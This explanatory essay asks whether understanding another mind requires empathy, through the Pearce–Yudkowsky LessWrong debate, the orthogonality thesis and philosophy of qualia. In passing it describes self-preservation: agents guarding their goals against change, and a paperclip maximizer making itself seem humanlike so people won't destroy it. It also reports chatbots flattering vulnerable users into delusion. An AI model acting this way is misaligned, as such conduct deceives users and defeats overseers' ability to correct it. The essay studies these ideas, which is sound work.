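# Does understanding another mind require empathy?

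## The question, the words it turns on and the 2013 exchange

Understanding another mind means, at the least, being able to work out what it will do. People who ask a friend for understanding generally also want the friend to have a sense of what they are going through, and perhaps some sympathy. Philosophers, psychologists and people who think about artificial intelligence disagree about how these are related, and above all about whether a mind could grasp someone's suffering completely and remain indifferent to it. If this is possible, cruelty need not involve any ignorance, and a very capable machine might know all about people without coming to care for them. Otherwise, anyone indifferent to suffering has failed to understand it fully.

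### The 2013 exchange

Both answers appeared in an argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The argument started from an example in *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), an introduction to the theory of rational choice written with another forum member. In the example, a diner named Jane must choose between a hamburger and monkfish without knowing how good the chef is. Under a cautious rule that compares options by their worst outcomes, Jane should order the hamburger, since almost any chef can make an edible one.

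David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for using biotechnology to end suffering, objected in the comments that Jane was still irrational because she had ignored the cow, whose preference not to be harmed was much stronger than Jane's preference for a burger. In Pearce's view, a rational agent gives impartial weight to every first-person perspective. Another commenter replied that the forum used "rationality" to mean getting what one wants and believing what is true, a definition that doesn't specify what anyone should want.

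Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum, then introduced the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. He wrote that such an agent would know perfectly well that it was making people unhappy and would not care. Pearce replied that if the agent ever discovered what pain and pleasure feel like from the inside, its goals ought to change. Anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture, he wrote, "simply hasn't understood it". (The sentence also appears in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of Pearce's postings on his own website.) Yudkowsky answered that an agent with no capacity for pleasure or pain could model, predict and manipulate happy people, and could work out every fact about happiness that affects the number of paperclips, which would leave it nothing more to understand.

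One commenter parodied Pearce's sentence, arguing that by the same reasoning, anyone who does not want to maximize paperclips has failed to understand their ineffable appeal. The user shminux offered psychopaths as a human counterexample, since they may read others well and exploit what they learn without feeling anything on the victim's behalf.

In the comments that HedWeb preserves, Pearce conceded that a psychopath can often predict other people better than they can predict themselves, and can know that a victim suffers. He also agreed that one can imagine a "narrow" superintelligence turning cows and humans alike into paperclips, with no insight into what this was like for them. But he did not accept that such a machine would understand what it was doing. He used the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that does understand, meaning one that grasps both the physical facts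 and every subject's first-person experience. The two men were therefore closer on whether a ruthless and very capable machine is possible than the tone of the thread suggests. They disagreed about whether the machine would be missing anything, and whether supplying what was missing would change what it did.

### The orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky's example illustrates a general claim that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" refers to the axes of a graph. If one axis measures intelligence and the other lists goals, nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. Bostrom's examples include an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to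 count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The reasoning behind the thesis is that an agent can search for effective plans in pursuit of any goal.

The caveats concern the edges of the graph. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold complicated motives. For an agent to have a goal, the goal may need to connect properly with how the agent makes decisions, which also takes some processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

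Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoided the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom took no side on this, but observed that the man might be an excellent planner.

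The thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though readers sometimes take it for a forecast. It assigns no probabilities, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom expected simple goals such as sand-counting to be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values. The thesis also doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal they chose, or that a particular agent's behavior would be impossible to predict. One might predict it, for example, from the designers' intentions or from the fact that survival helps with almost any long-term goal.

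Bostrom also considered a view close to Pearce's, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. He argued that the thesis could be true even then, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. The same argument applies to pain, since a machine might plan brilliantly and have no access to what agony is like. Pearce could then be right about understanding and Bostrom about intelligence. But this works only if an agent can predict people superbly without the missing faculty, which some people doubt.

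Even an agent with the faculty might go on making paperclips, because its desire to make them could be much stronger than any desire it had to relieve pain. Bostrom pointed out that even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could still outweigh them. Understanding would therefore count against the thesis only if it moved an agent strongly enough to compete with its other desires.

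### Three senses of "understanding"

One participant in the thread distinguished three meanings of "understanding" that people had been conflating. The least demanding is modeling and predicting someone accurately. The second adds knowing the quale (plural "qualia"), the felt quality of an experience, such as the hurtfulness of pain. The third adds empathizing to both. The participant thought the ordinary meaning of "understanding" might include knowing the quale, but found including empathy "too much of a stretch".

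The participant later corrected "empathizing" to "sympathizing", explaining that "empathize" is perhaps closer to knowing the quale, or wavers between that and something stronger. The participant added that an agent could know every quale another was experiencing and still not care. Under the original wording, a torturer who vividly senses the victim's terror and enjoys the thought of it might have qualified for the richest kind of understanding, but the correction rules this out.

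Predictive understanding, the first of these senses, is having a model of a mind accurate enough to predict and influence what it does. Phenomenal understanding is knowing what the other's experience is like for them. Motivational understanding is grasping another's state in a way that includes being moved by it, for example to relieve their pain. In the participant's list, each sense contained the one before, but real cases do not always follow that pattern. Someone with a history of migraine knows something of what a stranger's migraine is like but may be unable to predict what the stranger will do next.

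### Empathy, concern and shared values

The participant's slip between "empathize" and "sympathize" has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, English had no word "empathy" until 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, people mostly used "sympathy" instead. Psychologists then used the new word so loosely that one definition from 1969 covered envy, and even pleasure at another person's misfortune, as long as the observer was responding emotionally to the other person's feelings.

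Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, by any means, and need not involve any feeling. For example, someone who knows that a colleague has depression, and knows how the illness works, can infer that she is sad. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it, while keeping track of whose feeling it is. Keeping track separates it from contagion, which makes one newborn cry when another does. Concern, which many writers call sympathy or compassion, is wanting another's good for their sake. It is directed at the other person's trouble and need not resemble what they feel, so a parent's concern for a terrified child may be calm.

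These responses often occur together, as at a funeral, and researchers have trouble telling them apart in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless describes the link between affective empathy and concern as contingent, and each can occur without the other. Recognising that someone is in need may be enough for concern, even without shared feeling. A person may also feel so much of another's distress that they cannot think about the other person at all. This self-centred reaction is called personal distress, and leaving the room may relieve it as well as helping would. This complicates Pearce's remark about torture. A witness could be profoundly disturbed and want only to get away, so Pearce needs understanding to produce concern as well as disturbance.

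None of the three is the same as sharing someone's values. Suppose a negotiator is on the phone with a man whose brother has been murdered, and who is now outside the killer's house with a gun. She uses cognitive empathy to work out what he believes and what might make him fire. As she listens, she may feel some of his grief and rage, and she may come to care what happens to him, but she still does not want the killer dead. Her concern gives her a reason to stop him from doing what he most wants to do, because she can see what the shooting would do to the rest of his life. A cousin may want the killer dead as much as the man does, yet neither understand the man nor care about him.

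Pain tends to hide this difference between concern and agreement, because a person in agony wants the agony to stop and so does anyone who cares about them. But someone can care about a person who wants revenge without wanting the revenge too. The parody in the thread depends on treating concern and agreement as the same. Even if understanding a paperclip maximizer led someone to wish it well, they would not therefore value paperclips for their own sake, though they might make it a few out of kindness.

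### "Internalist" and "externalist"

The main division over the word "understanding" is between an internalist and an externalist sense. In the internalist sense, being moved by another's pain is part of understanding it or follows necessarily from understanding it. In the externalist sense, being moved is separate from understanding and may or may not accompany it.

Both labels come from a debate in moral philosophy about people who sincerely judge that an act is wrong. Internalists hold that such a judgement necessarily brings some motivation not to do the act, so a person with no inclination to refrain has not really made the judgement. Externalists hold that the motivation depends on something further, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people have and a few may lack. Pearce's sentence about torture follows the internalist pattern, because he treats the absence of a response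 as proof that the person never understood.

The debates about moral judgement and understanding are alike only in structure. Someone could be an internalist about moral judgement and an externalist about understanding if they think that knowing what agony is like does not yet amount to judging it bad. Yudkowsky proposed calling Pearce's position "moral realism", by which he meant the view that some facts compel every mind that comes to know them. Pearce did not think he needed moral realism. On HedWeb he maintains that a person can reject it and still think understanding requires more than modelling and prediction.

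In the theory of knowledge, "internalist" and "externalist" mean something else. An internalist says that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, while an externalist says that other facts can justify it, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. Whether someone's beliefs about another mind are justified is a separate question from whether those beliefs move them.

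### What would have to follow from what

A participant whom Pearce addressed as Rob did the most to separate the issues. Rob asked how far an experience such as anguish can exist without the wish for it to end. He also asked whether knowing every fact about a creature requires having its experiences. He pointed out that someone could consistently hold that pain always motivates whoever feels it, yet deny that an agent must feel a cow's pain to know everything about the cow.

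One disputed claim, therefore, is that a machine that became good enough at predicting people would at some point need phenomenal knowledge, such as knowing what pain is like. Yudkowsky rejected this claim. Psychopaths, though prominent in the thread, are poor evidence either way because they have felt pain and can draw on that experience.

The second step is from phenomenal knowledge of another's suffering to being moved by it. Pearce's case rests on this step, and psychopaths are a better test here, provided that they do know what their victims' pain is like. If both steps hold, any agent that could accurately predict suffering creatures would be at least somewhat moved by them, and a paperclip maximizer would stay fully committed to its goal only if its desire for paperclips outweighed that effect. If either step fails, this argument does not show that intelligence leads to compassion.

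The step from understanding to shared values is independent of both. It may mean that people adopt the values of those they understand, which the negotiator's case makes hard to believe. It may also mean that people must already share some of another person's values to make sense of that person. This second reading is more plausible, and it can be true of an outlook as a whole but false of a particular goal. The man with the gun may make no sense to the negotiator unless she sees a brother's death as a loss, but she can see it that way and still want him to put the gun down.

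## The view that an accurate model is full understanding

Yudkowsky set out his side of the dispute in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), four years before he argued with Pearce. The essay begins with how people predict one another. He argued that a brain is too complicated for anyone to build a theory of it from scratch in a lifetime, the way people study gravity or a car. Instead, people can make their own brains, which are much like everyone else's, behave in a similar way to another person's. For example, someone can guess how a friend will take the loss of her job by imagining losing their own.

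Yudkowsky calls this "empathy", and it is one form of what psychologists call cognitive empathy. He uses "sympathy" for another mechanism, which makes people smile when others smile and hurt when others hurt. That is closer to affective empathy than to concern, but sharing a friend's pain gives a person a reason to prevent it, and Yudkowsky thinks sympathy leads people to help.

He suggests that sympathy began with relatives and spread to allies. Natural selection could have given people a specific urge to feed their friends, as vampire bats share blood with one another, but sharing a friend's feelings leads people to help in many more ways. Brains were already imitating other brains to predict them, so sharing their feelings required only a small change. This account of evolution is a conjecture, but the argument about machines depends only on the claim that sympathy is an addition to prediction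 and that a mind with a different history might lack it.

In Yudkowsky's view, an artificial agent would have no reason to copy the human method. It could set aside some computing power, build a separate model of the person with whatever algorithms suited the job, and keep the results apart from its own state. The other mind would be "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger". A paperclip maximizer that still needed people's cooperation would work out how to treat them so that they liked it, and would smile at them if smiling helped. To imagine how it would see people, Yudkowsky recommends thinking of oneself as something like a woodsaw with levers. Some levers produce coins and others might fire a bullet, so the operator has to learn the right order in which to pull them.

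The gap in this argument is Yudkowsky's assumption that a sufficiently capable machine could work out a theory of the mind from scratch, which he says people cannot do. More speed and memory make the assumption plausible, but someone who thinks that predicting people requires feelings like theirs will reject it.

### The design argument

In 2013 Pearce tried to imagine how a mind could come to see paperclips as supremely valuable. He suggested that electrodes in the brain's reward centres, behavioural conditioning, or the promise of a paradise for faithful paperclippers might produce a fanatic. Yudkowsky replied that he did not mean a creature like that, and described how someone would build the agent he meant.

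An agent that maximizes paperclips needs a model of the world that gives the probability of each result of each available action. The agent starts by treating simpler hypotheses as more probable and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. It also needs a way to search through possible actions, including long plans, and a rule for choosing among them. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, meaning the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent applies the same rule to proposals for changing its own program.

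An agent with this design feels no pleasure when a paperclip appears and doesn't believe that paperclips are good. A commenter pointed out that it would answer a speech about the horrors of torture only if answering led to more paperclips, and would then say whatever produced the most. People are therefore wrong to imagine it responding with a speech about the horrors of a world without paperclips. Another commenter imagined a paperclip maximizer that was hopeless with machinery but had become a village's therapist and life coach, trading good advice for handmade paperclips.

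Yudkowsky claimed that the only way to rule out such an agent is to rule out accurate calculation. Suppose that a superintelligence can answer factual questions about how many paperclips an action would lead to, which plans would lead to a great many, and which other possible minds would be good at working these things out. A builder could then connect the answers to whatever controls its actions, and the result would be a paperclip maximizer.

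People already do such calculations without caring about the product. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article he edited with others, Yudkowsky supposes that an alien credibly offers a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of them. They would do it for the money, but their plans would be just as useful to an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

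One participant in the thread defended Pearce by arguing that a good planner needs a broad understanding of the world, and that nothing with a broad understanding would keep such narrow interests. On this view, the calculating part would itself come to care about suffering. Another participant, who sided with Yudkowsky, thought the design argument still had to show that a builder could extract the knowledge in usable form, which is not trivial with a general intelligence. The design argument therefore does not refute Pearce's defenders, but it requires them to say either that a superintelligence could not know certain facts about paperclips, or that nobody could get it to reveal them for this purpose.

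### One forecast, three agents

An agent's choice depends on both its forecast and its goal. Suppose an agent can do A, which makes 10 paperclips and has a 0.9 chance of causing someone pain of size 8, or B, which makes 7 paperclips and causes no pain. The expected pain from A is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The agent values each act at the number of paperclips it makes minus *w* times the expected pain, where *w* is the weight the agent gives to pain.

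| Weight on pain (*w*) | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 10 | 7 | A |
| 1 (averse to others' pain) | 2.8 | 7 | B |
| −1 (wants others' pain) | 17.2 | 7 | A |

The two acts are equally good when 10 − 7.2*w* = 7, which gives a *w* of about 0.42. The agent picks A if *w* is below that and B if it is above. All three agents have the same forecast, so the forecast alone doesn't show which act an agent will choose. An agent can care a little about pain and still cause it, since a *w* of 0.3 also leads to A.

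We also can't infer the weight from the choice alone. Suppose a person in pain would smash four paperclips. A would then yield 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4 paperclips on average, and the indifferent agent would switch to B. It would treat people well because it accurately predicted their retaliation, and would stop once they could no longer retaliate.

The example shows that prediction alone does not determine an agent's goals. It leaves open whether the forecast, which represents the pain as the number 8, contains everything to be understood about that pain. Yudkowsky would say that the number stands for a model as detailed as anyone likes, and that *w* can still be set separately. Pearce would say that an agent with the number but no idea of the agony has not understood what act A does, and that once it understood, *w* could not stay at zero. The example cannot settle this disagreement, because treating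 *w* as a separate term assumes the independence that Pearce denies.

### Keeping the model apart from the goals

The commenter shminux wrote that anyone designing a paperclip maximizer should keep the parts that model the environment, including its people, separate from the core that holds the instruction to make paperclips. Programmers similarly run untrusted software in a "sandbox", where it cannot alter the rest of the machine. The core could use a sandboxed model of a person to predict how that person would react to a threat, without taking on the person's fear. Shminux thought that most humans lack this separation and that psychopaths come close to having it.

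Pearce could object that a model sandboxed in this way gives the agent no real first-person perspective on anyone's suffering. Shminux was willing to concede this, and called the lack of such a perspective a feature of any sound design. Shminux also accepted that closely examining a suffering person in the sandbox might change the examiner's goals, but saw no reason to think it must.

A participant who sided with Pearce raised a different objection. An agent cannot tell in advance which knowledge will be useful, so it has to explore widely, and it might learn something that changes what it wants. Others replied that the agent could avoid dangerous knowledge, just as Gandhi would refuse to read a book that offered him the power to help people but would probably turn him evil. But Gandhi knows what the book would do to him, and someone learning about a new subject usually doesn't know beforehand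 how it will affect them.

Part of this worry comes from confusing a change of plan with a change in how much the agent cares about pain. If the agent with a *w* of 1 learns that the chance of pain from act A is 0.3 instead of 0.9, the value of A rises to 7.6 and the agent switches from B to A. The new evidence has changed its plan, but it still gives pain the same weight. People often call this a change of goals, but it is different from a change in *w*, and the design argument gives no reason why new evidence should change *w*.

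Errors and accidents might still change an agent's goals, and the agent would have a reason to guard against them. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so most agents will try to keep theirs. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others who can inspect them. One commenter imagined a paperclip maximizer making itself more humanlike for a while because people would otherwise destroy it.

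The participant who raised the difficulty also observed that if someone has to engineer the separation, it is not a feature of intelligent minds in general. That is a fair limit on shminux's proposal, which makes it plausible that a capable agent could model people thoroughly without its goals changing, but doesn't show whether a mind that developed some other way would have the same separation. If the goals of a mind without it did drift, they might drift in any direction, so Pearce would still need a reason to expect them to move towards kindness.

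### Armstrong's existence argument

Yudkowsky's design has a separate slot for the goal, but many real systems don't. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong accepts that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of agents with such a slot, since a programmer could put any goal in it. Neural networks and human beings lack one, so he looks for arguments that cover them too.

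He defends the thesis only for highly intelligent agents, and with caveats similar to Bostrom's. One caveat excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations. Informally, he counts something as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals.

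The argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong uses it only as a step. He imagines a similar agent, with some goal G and unlimited resources, trying to design the most effective agent for achieving G that could exist in the real world. If it succeeds, the result is a highly intelligent agent with goal G. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the design could exist even if nobody ever found it.

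Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that the designer would fail for some goal G. Armstrong adds that they must also expect a human society to fail, even if it badly wanted to build an efficient agent with goal G and had a million years and huge resources. The people in that society need not care about G themselves. A powerful being might have threatened to destroy them unless they produced the design, and promised never to use it. On the same view, alien societies would fail too, and no course of training or evolution could ever produce such an agent.

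He also argues from what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision. Someone could attach an Oracle to an AI with human-level ability and goal G. The weaker system would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and pick the best, so together they would act as a superintelligence with goal G. This is one way to extract the knowledge that the design argument requires. In the 2013 thread, Yudkowsky expected opponents to reply that the Oracle would be converted to the true morality and presumably would not help. He thought they would find it harder to argue that a superintelligence could not know something.

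Armstrong's argument is strong against the view that intelligence, as he defines it, guarantees kindness. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But his definitions of intelligence and goals concern performance, so an agent could satisfy both without understanding anyone in Pearce's sense. Pearce could accept most of the paper, since he allowed that a narrow superintelligence might turn people into paperclips.

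For agents that people could actually build, Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals, though he does not claim to have proved the thesis for them. He expects real designers to aim at a small part of the range of possible goals. His argument, like Bostrom's thesis, is not a forecast, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating such claims as forecasts. The same reasoning allows for kind superintelligences. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, another version of the encyclopedia article, includes nice agents among the possible designs, so long as someone paid a billion dollars to be nice could say how to do it.

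### Knowing what people want

Some critics of this line of thought have argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to see what its makers meant. In their view, a machine that took "maximize human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward, would be too confused about the world to do much harm. Later in 2013 Rob Bensinger, another contributor to LessWrong, answered with a story about a genie. Someone wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie understood the wish, had the power to grant it and bore the person no malice, but its own goals did not include doing what the person meant.

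Bensinger thought that the critics had also got the order of events wrong. Programmers write a machine's first goals when neither they nor the machine understands human values very well. A later, much cleverer version may understand those values perfectly, but it will use that knowledge to pursue the goals it already has. The programmers could tell the early version to adopt human values once it was clever enough to understand them, but they would need to specify what counts as adopting them, and any mistake in that would carry over to the later version. If they managed to make the machine care about what they really meant, accurate understanding would greatly help it to do as they wished, as it helps a good nurse.

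Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another AI researcher, still take this view. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe a mind that wants only to make tiny cubes of titanium. It could pass a written exam on ethics, and might be much better than people at working out which action is the most moral, but it would still choose the option that leads to the most cubes. They compare it to an alien that learns to predict exactly which jokes a person will laugh at but finds no joke funny, however good.

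*AI-Induced Psychosis*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025, uses chatbots as a present-day example. Chatbots such as ChatGPT readily agreed that one should not encourage delusions, and could describe how to avoid it. In long conversations, they still told vulnerable users that they were brilliant and had discovered important secrets. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chatbots to a man who says it is dangerous to flatter a friend on the edge of psychosis, and then flatters the friend anyway.

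The case shows that a system can state a rule without following it, but it is weaker evidence that the systems understood and did not care. A chatbot may be able to state the rule yet fail to recognize, three weeks into a conversation, that it applies. One man came out of his delusion partly because he asked a second chatbot, which immediately identified the first one's claims as baseless. When journalists at the *New York Times* tested the second chatbot, it fell into the same behavior. That would fit a system that loses track of what is going on as well as one that keeps track but continues anyway. Telling these apart would require checking what the system could predict about the user while it was flattering them.

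### Knowledge as narrowing down possibilities

These arguments all concern what an agent can predict and do. To conclude that an accurate model is *full* understanding, Yudkowsky also needs an account of what knowledge is. In the thread, he said that knowing something means correctly narrowing down the possible states of the world. Someone who learns that a face-down card is a heart has cut the possibilities from 52 to 13, and someone who learns that it is the queen of hearts has nothing left to learn about which card it is.

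On this account, the same applies to people. An agent that starts with no idea how a man will respond to a burn can rule out more possibilities as it learns about nerves, brains and this man in particular. Eventually it might predict what he will do to stop the pain, how he will describe it, and even the essay he will later write about how no description could capture it. Yudkowsky thought the agent would then have nothing more to understand, because nothing that happened afterwards would surprise it, even though it had never felt a burn. The agent might not be conscious at all, and elsewhere in the supplement he and Soares say that a superintelligence won't necessarily be.

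Yudkowsky also tried to explain why this conclusion seems wrong to so many people. A person's picture of their own mind contains elements that they cannot break down by introspection, and happiness is one of them. He thought that such an element carries an instruction to the brain, roughly to want more of this. When people imagine an agent without this element, they feel that it cannot really know what happiness is, because to them "knowing happiness" means having the element. He said that one could define knowledge so that the agent lacked some, but that the definition would be somewhat arbitrary and the agent would not need the missing knowledge to predict people better.

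His last point is his best. A perfect predictor must somehow represent whatever a feeling contributes to someone's behavior, or its predictions will go wrong. If a feeling contributes nothing to behavior, lacking it won't make the predictor less accurate.

But the account works only if a complete list of possibilities leaves out nothing about experience. One participant objected that an agent might learn that a certain stimulus produces a certain response and still not know that pain hurts. The participant thought that predicting correctly and ruling out possibilities were necessary for full understanding but might not be sufficient. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that once people could fully diagram what goes on in their minds when they talk about happiness, he expected them to see that another kind of mind could model every piece. Until then, he said, people who do not know why happiness feels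 so compelling should not be confident that he is wrong. This gives his opponents a reason to be less sure, but it also gives him one, since he had no such diagram either.

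## The view that understanding includes knowing what it is like, but not caring

Someone can agree with Pearce that a machine that has never felt pain does not fully understand it, and still agree with Yudkowsky that the machine would go on making paperclips. On this middle position, phenomenal understanding goes beyond predictive understanding, so an agent might predict everything a man with a burn will do without knowing what the burn is like for him. The position also holds that phenomenal understanding does not have to lead to concern, so an agent that did know what the burn is like might leave him in pain.

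### What a perfect predictor might miss

In *What Is It Like to be a Bat?* (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel held that a creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like, for that creature, to be it. He chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experiences, but most bats find their way by sonar, a sense that humans lack. A zoologist can learn how a bat's brain compares its shrieks with their echoes to work out an object's size and distance, but still won't know what this is like for the bat. Imagination doesn't help much either, because people who picture themselves with webbed arms and poor eyesight, hanging upside down in an attic, learn at most what it would be like for *them* to behave like a bat.

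Nagel thought that one person can often say correctly what another's experience is like, but only if the two are similar enough for one to adopt the other's point of view. He thought he could not do this for someone deaf and blind from birth. Intelligent Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will and still be unable to grasp human experience because of how their minds are structured.

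A predictor that has never felt pain is in the Martians' position, or a worse one. Nagel says that our own experience supplies the material for our imagination. People can at least suppose that bats feel some version of pain or hunger, because they have felt both themselves. A machine with no feelings would have no such experience to draw on. But it might still predict very well, since Nagel saw no comparable obstacle to studying a brain from the outside.

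The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson wanted an argument that did not depend on anyone's powers of imagination, as the Martian example might. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), he described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black and white room, through a black and white television. She learns all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson counts as physical both facts about wavelengths and nerves and facts about what each state of the brain does, including how it leads people to say "The sky is blue". When Mary leaves the room and sees colours, it seems obvious that she learns something. If so, she lacked some information even though she had all the physical information.

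Jackson thought the same argument worked for bodily sensations, and named "the hurtfulness of pains" as something physical information leaves out. A physiologist who has never been in pain could know which nerves fire in a burned hand and what the patient will do and say. On Jackson's view, the first time she burned herself, she would learn something about every patient she had studied.

Another of Jackson's characters, Fred, sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. If surgeons could give other people Fred's optical system, those people would find out what the extra colour is like, but not what it is like to be Fred. Jackson said he had never been asking for the latter. This matters for the argument about pain because an agent might likewise learn how a cow's pain hurts without taking on the rest of the cow's point of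 view, including what the cow wants.

Jackson concluded that physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, is false, but the middle position does not need that conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the argument starts from the claim that nobody could deduce certain truths about consciousness from the complete physical truth, then infers that the physical truth is not the whole truth. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the inference. Even if pain is nothing more than brain activity, a predictor that works entirely from physical facts might be unable to deduce what pain is like.

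Jackson also argued that qualia might have no effect on the physical world. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back the image of John Wayne's head, but the film and the projector produce both images. Similarly, events in the brain might produce both the hurtfulness of a burn and the movement of the hand away from the stove. The physiologist's ignorance would then not make her predictions any worse. This would also be a problem for Pearce, because if the hurtfulness of a pain doesn't move even the sufferer's own hand, it is hard to see how it could redirect a machine that found out about it. But few people would want to base the middle position on Jackson's argument, because it implies that the hurtfulness of pain plays no part in making anyone say "it hurts".

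### The reply that Mary gains abilities

The American philosopher David Lewis accepted that lessons cannot teach anyone what an experience is like, but argued that what they fail to provide is a set of abilities rather than information. His 1983 *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. People who taste it for the first time become able to recognise the taste, imagine it, and use that imagining to predict what they would do, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis credited this account to Laurence Nemirow, who had presented it in a 1979 dissertation. Lewis's 1988 paper *What Experience Teaches* lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising an experience.

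To show how someone could lack an ability without lacking any information, Lewis imagined a device with two parts. One, a data bank, stores what people tell it and reasons from that information. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognize the pattern later. The data bank might hold a complete description of a pattern the device has never encountered, but the device would still have no template for it, because such a machine need not be able to build templates from descriptions. When it encounters the pattern, it gains a template but no new information. Lewis suggested that people might be rather like this device.

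Lewis used "information" narrowly, to mean whatever rules out possibilities, which is what Yudkowsky meant by "knowledge" in the 2013 thread. He thought a defender of qualia could refute him by proving that Mary could rule out a new possibility. Schwarz writes in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* that almost everybody who writes about Lewis's reply misses this special use of the word, and so takes the reply to exclude any knowledge *that* something is so.

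If Lewis is right, a predictor that has never felt pain knows every fact about pain but lacks a template. It doesn't need one to predict people, since it can recognise their pain by other signs and work out their behaviour by other methods. It might also be able to acquire the template without suffering. Lewis's imaginary opponent admits that people could come to know the taste of Vegemite if someone produced "counterfeit traces" of the experience in them. A machine that could rewrite itself might install the traces of a burn and know what burns are like without ever having been hurt. A paperclip maximizer would do this only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

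Philosophers still disagree about the reply. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, defended Jackson against it. Some object that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so, in which case Mary cannot gain an ability without learning a fact. Another objection is that a person looking at an unfamiliar shade of red seems to know at that moment what it is like, even if a minute later they can neither picture it nor pick it out from similar shades.

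*Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, counts more than a thousand published papers about what Mary did or didn't know. Jackson himself changed sides, and by the time of his *Postscript on Qualia* he no longer thought that his original paper gave a reason to believe Mary learns anything new about how things are. His change of mind shows that what seemed obvious to him in 1982 was open to doubt, though it doesn't refute the argument.

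The middle position can be true whether knowing what an experience is like means knowing a fact or having a set of abilities. A patient with chronic pain may tell her doctor, "You don't understand what it is like," and she could be right in either case. But if the doctor lacks only abilities, the complaint is too weak to support Pearce's argument. A paperclip maximizer without those abilities would not be wrong or ignorant about how the world is, so nobody could accuse it of overlooking a fact that ought to have changed its mind.

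### Feeling another's pain without pity

Long before the thread, the German philosopher Max Scheler argued that someone can know what another's suffering is like and not care. He did so in *Das Mitgefühl* ("Fellow-Feeling"), the opening part of *The Nature of Sympathy* (1913, much enlarged in 1923). Scheler separated *Nachfühlen*, reproducing another's feeling, from *Mitfühlen*, feeling with them. He thought it made perfect sense to tell someone, "I know just how you feel, but I don't pity you." He also thought that historians, novelists and playwrights need a great gift for reproducing feelings but need not sympathize with their subjects.

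For Scheler, reproducing another person's feeling is more than judging that they have it. He compared it to hearing a melody in memory, which differs from merely remembering that one once heard it. The melody is there in some sense, though nobody is playing it. Likewise, someone can grasp the quality of another's feeling without coming to feel it. To understand a drowning man's terror, they do not have to feel even a weak terror themselves.

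Scheler's main evidence was cruelty. A cruel person senses the victim's pain and enjoys it more as it grows, so without reproducing the victim's feeling they would have nothing to enjoy. Scheler distinguished this from brutality, in which someone takes no account of what the other person feels. A brutal person still has some sense of the other's feelings, since nobody can be brutal to a man they have mistaken for a block of wood, but takes no pleasure in them. He treated a real inability to sense others' feelings as a separate defect, which he found in people with melancholia, who may be too absorbed in their own feelings to take in anyone else's.

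If this is right, a cruel person knows what the victim's pain is like and feels the opposite of concern. But Scheler was describing what cruelty seems to be like, and he did not measure what any torturer felt. A defender of Pearce can say that cruel people know only that the victim is in pain, not what the pain is like, and enjoy having caused it.

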